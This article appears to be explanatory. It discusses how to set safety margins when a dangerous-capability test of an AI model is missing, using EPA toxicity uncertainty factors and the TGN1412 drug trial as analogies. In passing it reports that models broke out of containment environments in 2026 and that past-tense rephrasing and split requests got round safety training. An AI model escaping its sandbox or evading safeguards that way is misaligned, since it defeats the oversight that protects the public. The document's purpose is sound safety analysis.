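# Setting safety margins when a dangerous-capability test is not run

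## What a missing test leaves unknown

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests mainly for weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. They compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Sometimes there is no result to compare, and somebody still has to decide whether to release the model.

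A test's endpoint, a term from medicine and toxicology, is the particular harm or capability it measures. Tests on the same broad subject can have very different endpoints, such as answering written questions about viruses and growing a virus in a laboratory. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) with those of a reference model, which the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill, such as practical laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of a harmful project, usually with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. When the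 concern is misuse by people, the simulation measures how much more often they succeed with the model than without it.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies built around such tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that itself tests AI models, compares them. Nine define capability thresholds. A model that reaches one typically needs tighter protection for its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and limits on what users can get from it. Nine policies include conditions for withholding a model's release if the safeguards are not good enough, and eight include conditions for halting development for the same reason.

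Most of these thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Somebody has to decide which test score matches that description, and the Frontier Model Forum counts this among the hardest parts of the work.

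### Why a test goes missing

The tests that come closest to the real harm tend to require the most time and resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biosafety laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Without any biology instruction, participants had to work out how to do five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, including choosing the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Full attendance would have taken nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper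 appeared in February 2026, by which time the models' developers had newer models in use.

No developer could run such studies for every release. The Frontier Model Forum calls them extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically, then applying the results to representative models. This policy leaves most models without the most realistic test by design.

Some tests are dangerous to run. Fully testing whether a model can help make a weapon means doing part of the work of making one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who run such a test or publish its results may break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The results could also help a reader who wants to make a weapon. Researchers therefore often use a proxy test, a safer or cheaper test whose result stands in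 for the one they did not run. For example, they measure how much a model helps someone culture a low-risk bacterium or synthesise a pharmaceutical. Tests in computer security have a similar problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or military systems, and should not try to, given that in the summer of 2026 models broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

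Testers also run short of access and time. Outside testers often get only limited access to a model, and governments classify much of the relevant data on weapons. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for developers, estimates that building one good suite of tests can occupy a small research team full-time for several months, and that running the tests may be only about a tenth of the total effort. The Frontier Model Forum gives a few days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck assessment once the finished model arrives. If the right test does not exist by then, it will not be ready before the planned release, and a company that delays the release may lose customers to competitors.

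A test can also be run but be too easy. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI systems that carry out work step by step, found that models already match or exceed experts on certain tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. When every leading model scores near the top, the scores no longer show which model is stronger, or how far the strongest exceeds what the test can measure. The test can still clear a weak model, because that model will score badly, but a harder test is needed for the strong ones, and it is missing.

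A developer may also skip a test because the new model seems close enough to its reference model. This reason takes the least effort to act on, and it depends entirely on how the developer judges "close enough".

### Error, an unsettled question, and no measurement

The laboratory trial shows why it helps to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty about a model's capabilities. Four participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). With counts so small, the ratio of the first success rate to the second could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this sort by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

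Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a threefold increase. The estimate of 1.4 is well below that, and the top of the interval, 2.6, is also below it. Because the developer has a measured value with an error range, it can use the data to decide how much margin to allow for chance. Here the margin needs to cover the distance from 1.4 to 2.6.

If the threshold is a twofold increase, the same trial, though well run, cannot show which side of it the model is on, because the interval runs from below one to above two. More participants would help here, but not when a result is inconclusive because of the test's ceiling or the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model showed in testing and what it could do with better prompting, better tools or further training. Apollo Research notes that testers have no principled way to measure how hard they tried, and no way to derive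 from their tests an upper limit on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes more generally that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Chemical weapons have had less attention from testers than biological ones, according to Bengio and colleagues. Nobody in the trial attempted any chemical synthesis, so its interval applies only to work with cells and viruses, and another thousand participants would not reduce the uncertainty about chemistry. To say anything about chemistry, a developer has to add an assumption that the trial did not test, for instance that a model which multiplies success in a biology laboratory by 1.4 does about the same in a chemistry laboratory.

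Let *x* be the measured result, *y* the missing one, and *f* the assumed link between them, so that the estimate of *y* is *f*(*x*). The estimate can be wrong because of an error in *x*, in *f*, or in both. The trial gives the likely size of the error in *x*, but the error in *f* can only be estimated from cases where someone measured both *x* and *y*. Without such cases, the margin for *y* is a matter of judgement, however precisely *x* is known.

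All the usual substitutes rely on a link between what was tested and what was not. A proxy test uses results from a harmless organism to judge a dangerous one, and a reference model uses last year's system to judge this year's. Cross-category extrapolation, which judges an untested endpoint from results on a different endpoint, depends most heavily on the link because the two endpoints may have little in common. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about high-risk areas without testing exhaustively in each. It also warns that two models may perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

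A model's performance on one task may not predict its performance on another, even when the tasks are closely related. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often produced wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which was done in the same building as part of the same workflow.

### Two meanings of "evaluation gap"

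The phrase "evaluation gap" has two uses in this field. Apollo Research uses it to mean that rigorous statements about safety require more and better tests than now exist. Company policies call for some tests that nobody has built yet, and the tests that do exist for an area of risk spot-check only a few of the ways things could go wrong.

For Bengio and colleagues, the gap is instead between how a model performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it turns out to be in the world. This gap would remain even if every planned test had been run. They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice format, for example, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut. Second, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models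 became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Third, testers cannot foresee every kind of failure. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round some models' safety training.

The laboratory trial is a good example of this second gap. Its organisers chose the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores overstated what novices could achieve. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues mention outside groups that added software around some models and reportedly got greater hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. A safety margin has to guard against such underestimates, and cases where tests exaggerated the danger are little help in deciding how large it should be.

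*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a notation that covers both meanings. It distinguishes the set of capabilities and behaviours relevant to the situation being assessed from the set that evaluation has "adequately characterized". A capability can fall outside the second set because nobody tested for it or because the test was a poor guide. On this reading, the evaluation gap is the difference between what people need to know to make a safety decision and what the completed tests can show. Running the missing tests narrows this gap only to the extent that their results are predictive.

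### The forms a margin can take

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the best estimate of a danger and the level at which someone acts. The oldest way to create one is to divide, as toxicologists do when they take a dose at which they saw no harm and divide it by an uncertainty factor, a number that accounts for something they do not know. If the dose was 50 milligrams and the factor is ten, they allow 5 milligrams. AI developers cannot easily copy this method, because capability has no dose and half the score on a benchmark does not mean half the danger.

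Developers can more easily lower the level that triggers action. If experts think the danger begins at a score of 80, the developer steps in at 60. Google DeepMind's policy works somewhat like this, with "alert thresholds" meant to give early warning that a model is approaching a critical capability level. Bengio and colleagues note that company policies differ in the size of such buffers, among other things. They also observe that these policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, rarely state in numbers how much risk is acceptable. When a threshold is defined only in words, it is hard to express the size of the buffer as anything but an opinion.

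A developer can also test sooner. Prompting methods and tools improve after a model's release, often quickly, so the Frontier Model Forum proposes adding a margin for these improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Developers can measure the interval between tests in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and a rough measure of how far a model has advanced since the last test.

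The developer can instead add the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needs them. This approach, called precautionary classification, treats a model as over the threshold because the evidence cannot show that it is under. Several companies did this in 2025. Its large advantage is that it requires no figure for the model's capability, but it does require evidence that the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The unknown is then how well the safeguards work, which may be easier to study than the model's capability.

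The other forms all start from a measurement: a safe level to divide, a score to compare with the lowered trigger, or an earlier test from which to count the months. They can't be applied to an endpoint that nobody has measured until someone links it to an existing result, and the margin must then also cover the weakness of that link.

Toxicologists, drug regulators and engineers have dealt with missing tests for much longer than AI developers have, and they often recorded how large a margin they chose and why. Some could later check the margin against the result of the missing test, when it was eventually run, or against what happened to the people and machines that depended on the margin.

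## The extra factor for a missing toxicity study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for chemicals that nobody has fully tested. When an important animal study is missing, it often divides the dose it would otherwise accept by an extra factor, usually 3 or 10. Toxicologists can check the size of this factor by taking chemicals that have the complete set of studies, leaving one study out, and seeing how much the accepted dose would change.

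The assessors are trying to estimate a reference dose, the amount of a substance that people can take in every day over a lifetime without an appreciable risk of harm. The estimate is supposed to hold for sensitive groups as well as the average adult. In EPA's *Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes Document* (2002), a technical panel explained the method factor by factor and proposed changes to it.

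### From an animal dose to a human limit

Assessors start with experiments in which groups of animals receive different daily doses. The highest dose at which the treated animals show no significant increase in harm over untreated ones is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. If there are several studies, the assessors usually pick the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose in the most sensitive species, because a limit that prevents this effect should prevent the others too. They then divide by as many as five uncertainty factors:

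reference dose = NOAEL ÷ (A × H × S × L × D)

A allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the test animals. (A margin based on animals can still be far too small for people, as it was in the 2006 trial of the drug TGN1412.) H allows for people who are more sensitive than average. S applies when the animals received the chemical for only part of their lives and the limit has to cover a human lifetime. L applies when even the lowest dose in the experiment did harm, so there is no NOAEL and the assessors have to start from a harmful dose. D is the factor for missing studies. The first four default to 10, and assessors set a factor to 1 when the data make it unnecessary.

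An invented pesticide has a NOAEL of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, from a study that lasted most of the animals' lives. Dividing by 10 for species and 10 for human variation gives a reference dose of 0.05. No study has tested how the pesticide affects reproduction over two generations of animals. According to EPA, assessors often use a D of 3 if either that study or a study of exposure before birth is missing, and may use 10 if both are. A D of 3 lowers the reference dose to about 0.017, and a D of 10 lowers it to 0.005.

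The 3 is shorthand for the square root of 10, about 3.16, which is half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. The agency therefore treats two factors of 3 as multiplying to 10, and a 3 and a 10 as multiplying to 30. Assessors also use a 3 when they have enough data to answer part of a question. For example, the species factor covers both how the body takes up and processes a chemical and how sensitive the tissues are once the chemical reaches them. If assessors can calculate the first part, they reduce A from 10 to 3. Few assessments use finer steps than these, and the panel warned that applying them rigidly could produce an illogical set of limits.

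The starting dose may harm a substantial minority of animals and still count as harmless, because studies can miss effects that common. Long-term studies typically use about 50 animals per group, and EPA estimates that most of them cannot detect an effect in fewer than about 10% of the animals. In an analysis of prenatal studies with 15 to 20 litters, the detection limit averaged 30% when researchers counted affected litters. Smaller studies miss more effects, so they also tend to give higher NOAELs and looser limits. None of the five factors corrects for this. The panel considered the problem but could not agree on a remedy.

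### What the missing study would have changed

Assessors can estimate how large D should be from chemicals that have had every test. Suppose a two-year rat study of one such chemical gave a NOAEL of 5, and a reproduction study gave 2. Without the reproduction study, the assessors would have started from 5 and set a limit 2.5 times too high. If the reproduction study had given 20, leaving it out would have made no difference, because assessors use the lower figure. Repeating this comparison for many chemicals gives a set of ratios, all at least 1, and D should be large enough to cover most of them.

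Dourson, Knauf and Swartout (1992), in *On reference dose (RfD) and its underlying toxicity data base*, made comparisons of this kind for pesticides, using two-year studies in dogs, rats and mice, and reproduction and developmental studies in rats. On average, the two-year dog and rat studies detected harm at similar doses, which were lower than those in the other three types of study. They concluded that the dog, rat, reproduction and developmental studies together were enough for a high-confidence reference dose, and that assessors with fewer studies needed an additional factor.

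For a pesticide that already has both two-year studies, this result suggests that running the missing reproduction study would typically have left the limit unchanged. The case for the factor is that results varied between species and between types of study, so an assessor with an incomplete set can't tell whether the missing study would have changed the limit for a particular chemical. The averages also don't measure severity, as Dourson and colleagues point out. If a chemical slightly enlarges the liver at one dose and causes birth defects at twice that dose, the comparison shows only that the liver study was more sensitive.

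Pesticides are unusual because regulators require so many studies of them. In 2005 the non-profit Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (TERA) extended the comparison to chemicals in two US government databases, calculating ratios between the NOAELs from five types of study. It then asked seven outside experts to criticise the work. Dourson, by then TERA's director, had helped prepare the analysis, so it was not a wholly independent check on the 1992 study.

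TERA's *Report of the Peer Consultation Meeting on the Scientific Rationale* (2005) records that most of the experts wanted to keep the factor but did not think the analysis could support particular values for it. One difficulty was that, outside the pesticide programme, laboratories tend to run a reproduction study when they have some reason to expect reproductive harm. Chemicals with complete data are therefore more likely to have been suspected of causing harm than chemicals without it, and their ratios may overstate what a typical missing study would have shown. AI developers would introduce the same bias if they ran their most expensive tests only on the models that already worried them.

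Several experts wanted the analysis to group chemicals by how they cause harm, since a factor averaged over all chemicals may be too large for one group and too small for another. They also noted that assessors look at everything known about a chemical and related chemicals, whereas the analysis looked only at which of the five studies existed. EPA likewise tells assessors to consider the available evidence as well as the gaps. For instance, if the existing studies contain possible signs of damage to a developing nervous system, a missing detailed study of the nervous system should count for more.

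The experts were cautious about applying the factor to a different route of exposure. The ratios came from studies in which animals swallowed the chemical. Panel members agreed that such data could inform the choice of factor for a chemical that people breathe in, but said this did not mean the same number applies to both routes. Changing only the route, with the same chemical and type of harm, is a much smaller step than going from biology tests to chemistry.

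Some of the experts thought that a gap large enough to call for a bigger factor should be filled by running the study.

### The tenfold factor for children

Congress wrote one such margin into law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. When EPA decides how much pesticide residue may remain in food, it must use an additional tenfold margin for infants and children. The margin takes account of possible harm before and after birth, and of how complete the data are on both toxicity and exposure. EPA must keep the tenfold margin unless reliable data show that the exposure allowed under a different margin, which can be as low as 1, would be safe for children.

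The dispute was over how the children's factor should combine with D. A missing reproduction or prenatal study is a reason to apply D and also a gap in what is known about risks to the young. In the invented example, D is 10 if both studies are missing, and the reference dose is 0.005. An assessor who then applies the full children's factor gets 0.0005, having divided by 10 twice for largely the same missing studies.

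EPA's panel thought the five ordinary factors, properly applied, would protect the young in most cases, so the reference dose did not need a sixth. The agency's pesticide office could still apply part or all of the children's factor to any remaining concerns. These included uncertainty about how much of a pesticide children encounter, which D does not address, and strong evidence that the young are especially susceptible. TERA's scientists also criticized the scientific advice that preceded the Act. They told the 2005 meeting that some groups, including the National Academy of Sciences, seemed unaware that the agency already had a factor for missing studies, such as studies of young animals.

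There is a case for the legal default even if it sometimes counts a gap twice. Under the Act, anyone who wants a smaller margin must justify it, and can do so only with data, whereas the agency's ordinary method has assessors choose D case by case and justify each factor they choose.

### Where the agency stops multiplying

If all five factors were 10, the combined factor would be 100,000. The panel called this inappropriate, partly because the factors overlap. It also thought that data with maximum uncertainty in all five areas, and perhaps even in four, were unlikely to support any reference dose. It recommended a combined factor of no more than 3,000, and advised against setting a value when four or more areas called for the full 10. Until then the maximum had been 10,000 for substances people swallow and 3,000 for those they inhale. The agency describes the 2002 document as a review and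 not as guidance, so the 3,000 limit is only the panel's advice.

The invented pesticide reaches the ceiling quickly. Differences between species and among humans account for a factor of 100. If the longest study were short-term, S would bring the total to 1,000. A missing reproduction study would bring it to 3,000, giving a reference dose of about 0.0017. If the short-term study had also found harm at its lowest dose, L would raise the total to 30,000, and under the panel's advice the assessors would set no value. A separate rule can stop the process earlier. If a chemical has neither a lifetime study nor a shorter one of the accepted type, the agency does not derive a lifetime limit, whatever factor is proposed.

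The rule reflects a limit on how much missing evidence dividing by a larger number can make up for. A developer could adopt a similar rule by deciding in advance how many tests it may skip before it must stop adjusting its existing scores and either run a test or add safeguards.

### What multiplication assumes

When the agency multiplies its factors together, it assumes something about how often several things go wrong at once. A simple model shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

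For each source of uncertainty there is some true correction for the chemical in question, which the assessors do not know. If people are in fact four times as sensitive as rats, the true species correction is 4. Suppose that across many chemicals these corrections follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose also that the median is 1, so that people are more sensitive than the animals for half of the chemicals and less sensitive for the other half, and that 95% of the corrections are below 10. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is therefore

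s = ln 10 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

Now take two such corrections and multiply them, which adds their logarithms. If they are independent, so that a large value of one says nothing about the other, their variances add, and the standard deviation for the product is

√(1.40² + 1.40²) ≈ 1.98.

The 95th percentile of the product is then e raised to the power 1.645 × 1.98, or about 26. The factor of 100 that an assessor gets by multiplying 10 by 10 is at about the 99th percentile. If the two corrections are perfectly correlated, so that a chemical with a large value of one always has an equally large value of the other, the standard deviations themselves add up to 2.80, and the 95th percentile of the product is exactly 100.

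An assessor who wants to cover 95% of chemicals should thus divide by 26 in one case and by 100 in the other. The gap widens with more factors:

| Number of tenfold factors | Product | 95th percentile if independent | Chance that the true correction exceeds the product, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.05% |

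Full independence and perfect correlation are both extremes. If human livers break down a chemical more slowly than rat livers do, some people may also break it down much more slowly than others, for example because of a genetic difference. Large values of A and H would then tend to occur together, and the right factor would lie between 26 and 100. An AI developer that combines a margin for weak elicitation with one for a skipped test also makes an assumption about how the two are correlated, even if it doesn't state it.

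Correlated corrections are separate but tend to be large together, which is a reason to keep the full product. EPA's panel was worried instead about overlap, where two factors cover the same thing and multiplying them counts it twice. D and the children's factor partly overlap.

The median of 1 is a plausible starting point for A, since people may be more or less sensitive than rats. It cannot be right for L, because the harmless dose must be below the lowest harmful one. It does not suit D either, because the most sensitive effect decides the limit, so studying a further effect can lower the limit but cannot raise it. If two independent corrections each have a median of 3.16 instead, with the 95th percentile still at 10, the 95th percentile of their product is about 51, almost twice the earlier figure, which removes much of the apparent excess in multiplying 10 by 10.

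### Are the factors more than a convention?

The hundredfold margin dates from 1954, when Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it to cover differences between species and among people. Critics object that the present system still uses tenfold factors largely out of habit. According to slides from a presentation published by the Society for Risk Analysis (2020), assessors assume that the factors for species and human variation are conservative, but nobody has established by how much, or what fraction of the population they protect. The resulting limits become more conservative as the number of factors grows, so the "safe" doses of two chemicals can give very different levels of protection.

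Some evidence supports the defaults. EPA cites an evaluation which concluded that a tenfold factor for human variation would cover more than 99% of people, although it did not specifically consider children. For L, *Bayesian methods for uncertainty factor application for derivation of reference values* (Simon, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) uses 175 long-term studies in which researchers had identified both a harmful and a harmless dose. The harmful dose was typically 4.5 times the harmless one. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution with the reported spread, a factor of 10 would be enough in about 93% of cases. This figure partly reflects which doses the researchers chose to give, since the ratio cannot be smaller than the gap between those doses.

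But assessors rarely depart from the default. EPA counted 392 reference values in its database of chemical assessments, and assessors had reduced the factor for human variation below 10 in only 15 of them. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp question whether the defaults err on the safe side. They challenge the common belief that the usual factor of 100 combines worst cases, and the claim that it leaves enough room to protect people exposed to several chemicals at once.

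Probabilistic methods are the main alternative. An assessor replaces each fixed factor with a distribution, combines the distributions, and reads off the dose that gives a chosen level of confidence. The US National Research Council suggested this for the agency's assessments in 2014, and the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme endorsed probabilistic approaches in guidance the same year. Simon and colleagues worked out how the agency could adopt them. Dourson was one of the four authors, and another was employed by the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers.

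Their main example is phenol, an industrial chemical. EPA fitted a curve to the animal data to find the dose that causes a small, chosen level of harm. This depends less on which doses the experimenters picked than using a NOAEL does. The best estimate was 157 milligrams per kilogram a day, with a lower confidence limit of 93. EPA divided 93 by 300 (10 for species differences, times 10 for human variation, times 3 for missing data) to get a reference dose of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day. The data on phenol were fairly complete, but a single short study had suggested possible effects on the blood and nobody had followed it up.

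The National Research Council treated the 300 as a high percentile of one combined distribution and got 0.5. Simon and colleagues gave each of the three factors that make up the 300 its own distribution, assumed they were independent, and got about 5. All three figures come from the same animal data. The tenfold difference between the two probabilistic results comes almost entirely from the assumption about correlation, because treating the 300 as a single factor is mathematically the same as assuming its three parts always rise and fall together.

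Across 24 of the agency's assessments, the independent method raised the limits by an average of 3 to more than 30 times, depending on how many factors the agency had used and how sophisticated the assessment was. These increases don't measure how overcautious the agency had been, because the calculations gave every factor a median of 1 to allow comparison, an assumption Simon and colleagues themselves call clearly incorrect. The calculations also kept the old default of 10, treating it as the 95th percentile of each distribution.

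The method does require assessors to state their assumptions, so other people can test them. For example, they can replace an assumed distribution for L with measured ratios from the 175 studies. Doing the same for D would require a better analysis of fully tested chemicals than the one the 2005 panel reviewed.

Toxicologists can also replace a missing animal test with a computer prediction from a chemical's structure. *Analyzing and Accounting for Uncertainty in Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship (QSAR) Prediction* (Achar, 2025) compares such predictions with measurements for 6,410 compounds. For each compound, researchers had already measured the dose that kills half of the rats that swallow it, which regulators use to sort chemicals into hazard categories. One prediction program, TEST, put 20% of the compounds in too mild a category, and another, CATMoS, put 10%. A deliberately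 cautious combination of the two reduced the share to 8%, but it put 39% of the compounds in too severe a category, compared with 24% for TEST and 25% for CATMoS. The combination underestimated the hazard of roughly 130 fewer compounds than CATMoS alone and overestimated the hazard of about 900 more.

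## The 2006 TGN1412 drug trial: a large margin on the wrong measurement

Drug companies use similar arithmetic to decide how much of a new drug to give the first person. In 2006 the German company TeGenero started its human trial of TGN1412 at about 1/500 of the dose that macaques had tolerated. All six volunteers who received the drug were in intensive care within 16 hours.

TGN1412 is an antibody that TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attaches to CD28, a receptor on T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need a signal through a different receptor to become active, but TGN1412 can activate them without it. In animals the drug mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain immune reactions, and did no detectable harm.

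### How TeGenero arrived at the first dose

*Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation by Sims, a member of a drug industry taskforce, gives the steps of the calculation. According to a later review, *TGN1412*, the highest dose that did the macaques no harm was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given weekly for four weeks. Small animals often tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than people do, so companies usually convert the dose by body surface area. For macaques, they divide by about 3.1, which gave a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. US guidance from 2005 called for a further safety factor of more than 10, so a company could have started just below 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero divided the human equivalent by 160 and started at 0.1 mg/kg.

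This was a cautious choice by the standards of the time. But Sims notes that nobody had adjusted the figure for the exposure expected in people, or for differences between species in how strongly the drug binds and acts. The ratio of 500 also depends on which animal result is the starting point. *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines* (Breckenridge, 2006), a presentation from the UK drug regulator (the MHRA), gives the same ratio but also lists the highest dose with no effect of any kind, harmful or not, as 0.3 mg/kg, which is three times the first human dose.

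The margin looks smaller still when one asks how many receptors the drug would reach. If a drug's concentration is *C*, and half the receptors are occupied at a concentration *K*, the occupied share is roughly

*C* ÷ (*C* + *K*).

For a person weighing 70 kilograms, Sims puts *C* just after the infusion at 18.7 nanomoles per litre and *K* at 1.88. The share of occupied receptors is then 18.7 ÷ 20.6, or about 91%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports that the official inquiry, by the Expert Scientific Group on Phase One Clinical Trials (2006), put it between 86.2% and 90.9%. At 50 mg/kg the formula gives more than 99.9%. Dividing that dose by 500 therefore lowered the share only to about 91%, because the higher dose was far more than the receptors could bind.

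### What happened to the volunteers

On 13 March 2006, in a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who later treated the six, describes what followed. Trial staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. The earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so most of the men had the drug in their blood before anyone could have reported a symptom.

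Within 90 minutes all six men had a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Their blood pressure fell. Over the following hours their lungs and kidneys began to fail, and their blood stopped clotting normally. Eight hours after the infusions, the median count of lymphocytes (the group of white blood cells that includes T cells) had fallen by 97%. The men spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care. All survived, though one lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the UK laboratory that tested the remaining drug.

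The tests found no contamination, and the MHRA found no dosing error. Its chief executive, Kent Woods, said the drug apparently had an effect in people that had not appeared in animals "at much higher doses", according to The Scientist's *UK drug trial effects were unpredicted*.

The large margin had also helped to justify the ten-minute intervals. A working group of the Academy of Medical Sciences said the usual practice was to dose one person and wait. *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* (BMJ, 2006) reports the MHRA's reply that giving everyone the drug within two hours had seemed reasonable because the safety margin was so large. If the trial staff had waited two hours after dosing the first man, they would probably not have dosed the others. The regulator accepted a margin that protected the volunteers against one kind of error as a reason to skip a precaution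 that would have protected them against others.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, sent to the ethics committee before the trial, which described the risk of a noticeable cytokine reaction as low but did not exclude it. TeGenero expected the drug to act mainly on regulatory T cells because it had done so in rodents, yet most human T cells carry CD28. The working party thought the root cause might be an earlier failure to investigate adequately why a drug that could bind to most T cells should affect only a few of them.

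### Why the macaques did not react

The macaques had seemed a good choice because the drug binds to their CD28 receptor much as it does to the human one. One early suspicion was that the two receptors differed slightly. Researchers checked this in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) by sequencing the CD28 gene in 25 monkeys of two species. The part of the receptor outside the cell, where the antibody attaches, was identical to the human version. The antibody also bound to monkey and human T cells to a similar extent, but in monkey cells it did not set off the calcium signal that normally accompanies activation.

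Later work pointed to a difference between humans and macaques in which cells carry the receptor, CD28. Effector memory T cells, which form after an infection and react quickly if it returns, release most of the cytokines in response to TGN1412. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* (2016) explains that these cells keep their CD28 in people, but that macaque helper T cells lose it as they turn into effector memory cells. The drug could therefore bind to other T cells in a macaque but not to the ones that would have caused the cytokine storm. Tests in laboratory rodents gave no better warning, because the animals live in such clean conditions that they do not develop effector memory cells.

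This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody design, argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, which must attach to separate receptors before the T cells respond.

The safety factor of 160 allowed for people being more sensitive than macaques. If people had been 100 times as sensitive, the volunteers' dose of 0.1 mg/kg would have affected them about as much as a human-equivalent dose of 10 mg/kg affects a macaque. Macaques had tolerated 50 mg/kg, a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg. The calculation works for any ratio up to 160, but it assumes that macaques would have the same reaction at some higher dose. If macaques lack the cells that produce the reaction, their tolerance of 50 mg/kg is not evidence about the dose at which people would react. *Biotherapeutics*, a 2018 review of safety testing for antibodies, states the general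 rule that if a drug has little or no action in an animal, the absence of harm in that animal is not a measure of safety.

A larger factor could have protected the volunteers. Dividing the human equivalent dose by 16,000, for example, would have given a starting dose of 0.001 mg/kg. But TeGenero could not have determined from the macaque results that it should use 16,000 instead of 160, so the right factor would have had to come from evidence about human cells.

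AI developers can run into the same problem with a low test score. Suppose a model fails every task in a cyberattack test because the testers did not provide a tool that attackers would give it. Multiplying its success rate by 160 still gives zero. The developer first needs to find out whether the model failed for a reason that would also hold outside the test.

### Starting from the smallest expected effect

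The main alternative is to start from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, the lowest dose expected to have any effect in a person. Companies estimate it from how tightly the drug binds to human receptors, how human cells respond to it in the laboratory, and studies of similar drugs in animals. They then compare this dose with the one calculated from animal toxicity. Sims describes the change as starting with the lowest dose thought to be active instead of the highest dose thought to be safe.

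She makes two dose estimates for TGN1412. The first uses the mouse antibody from which TeGenero had developed the drug. That antibody made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2.5 litres of plasma, so a dose of 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.003 mg/kg for a 70-kilogram person, would produce that concentration. The second estimate, 0.001 mg/kg, is the dose at which the drug would occupy no more than about 10% of its receptors. Such a low share is appropriate because TGN1412 activates its receptor, whereas 90% may be acceptable for a drug that blocks one.

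*Effective Implementation of the revised EMA First-into-Human (FiH) Guidance* reports the official inquiry's finding that basing the starting dose on the MABEL would have reduced it at least 20-fold. Breckenridge's MABEL of 0.005 mg/kg agrees with that finding.

| Basis for the first dose | Dose (mg/kg) | Compared with the dose given |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque result with a tenfold safety factor | 1.6 | 16 times higher |
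| Macaque result with TeGenero's factor of 160 | 0.1 | the dose given |
| MABEL according to Breckenridge | 0.005 | 20 times lower |
| Response of human T cells in the laboratory (Sims) | about 0.003 | about 30 times lower |
| About 10% of receptors occupied (Sims) | about 0.001 | about 100 times lower |

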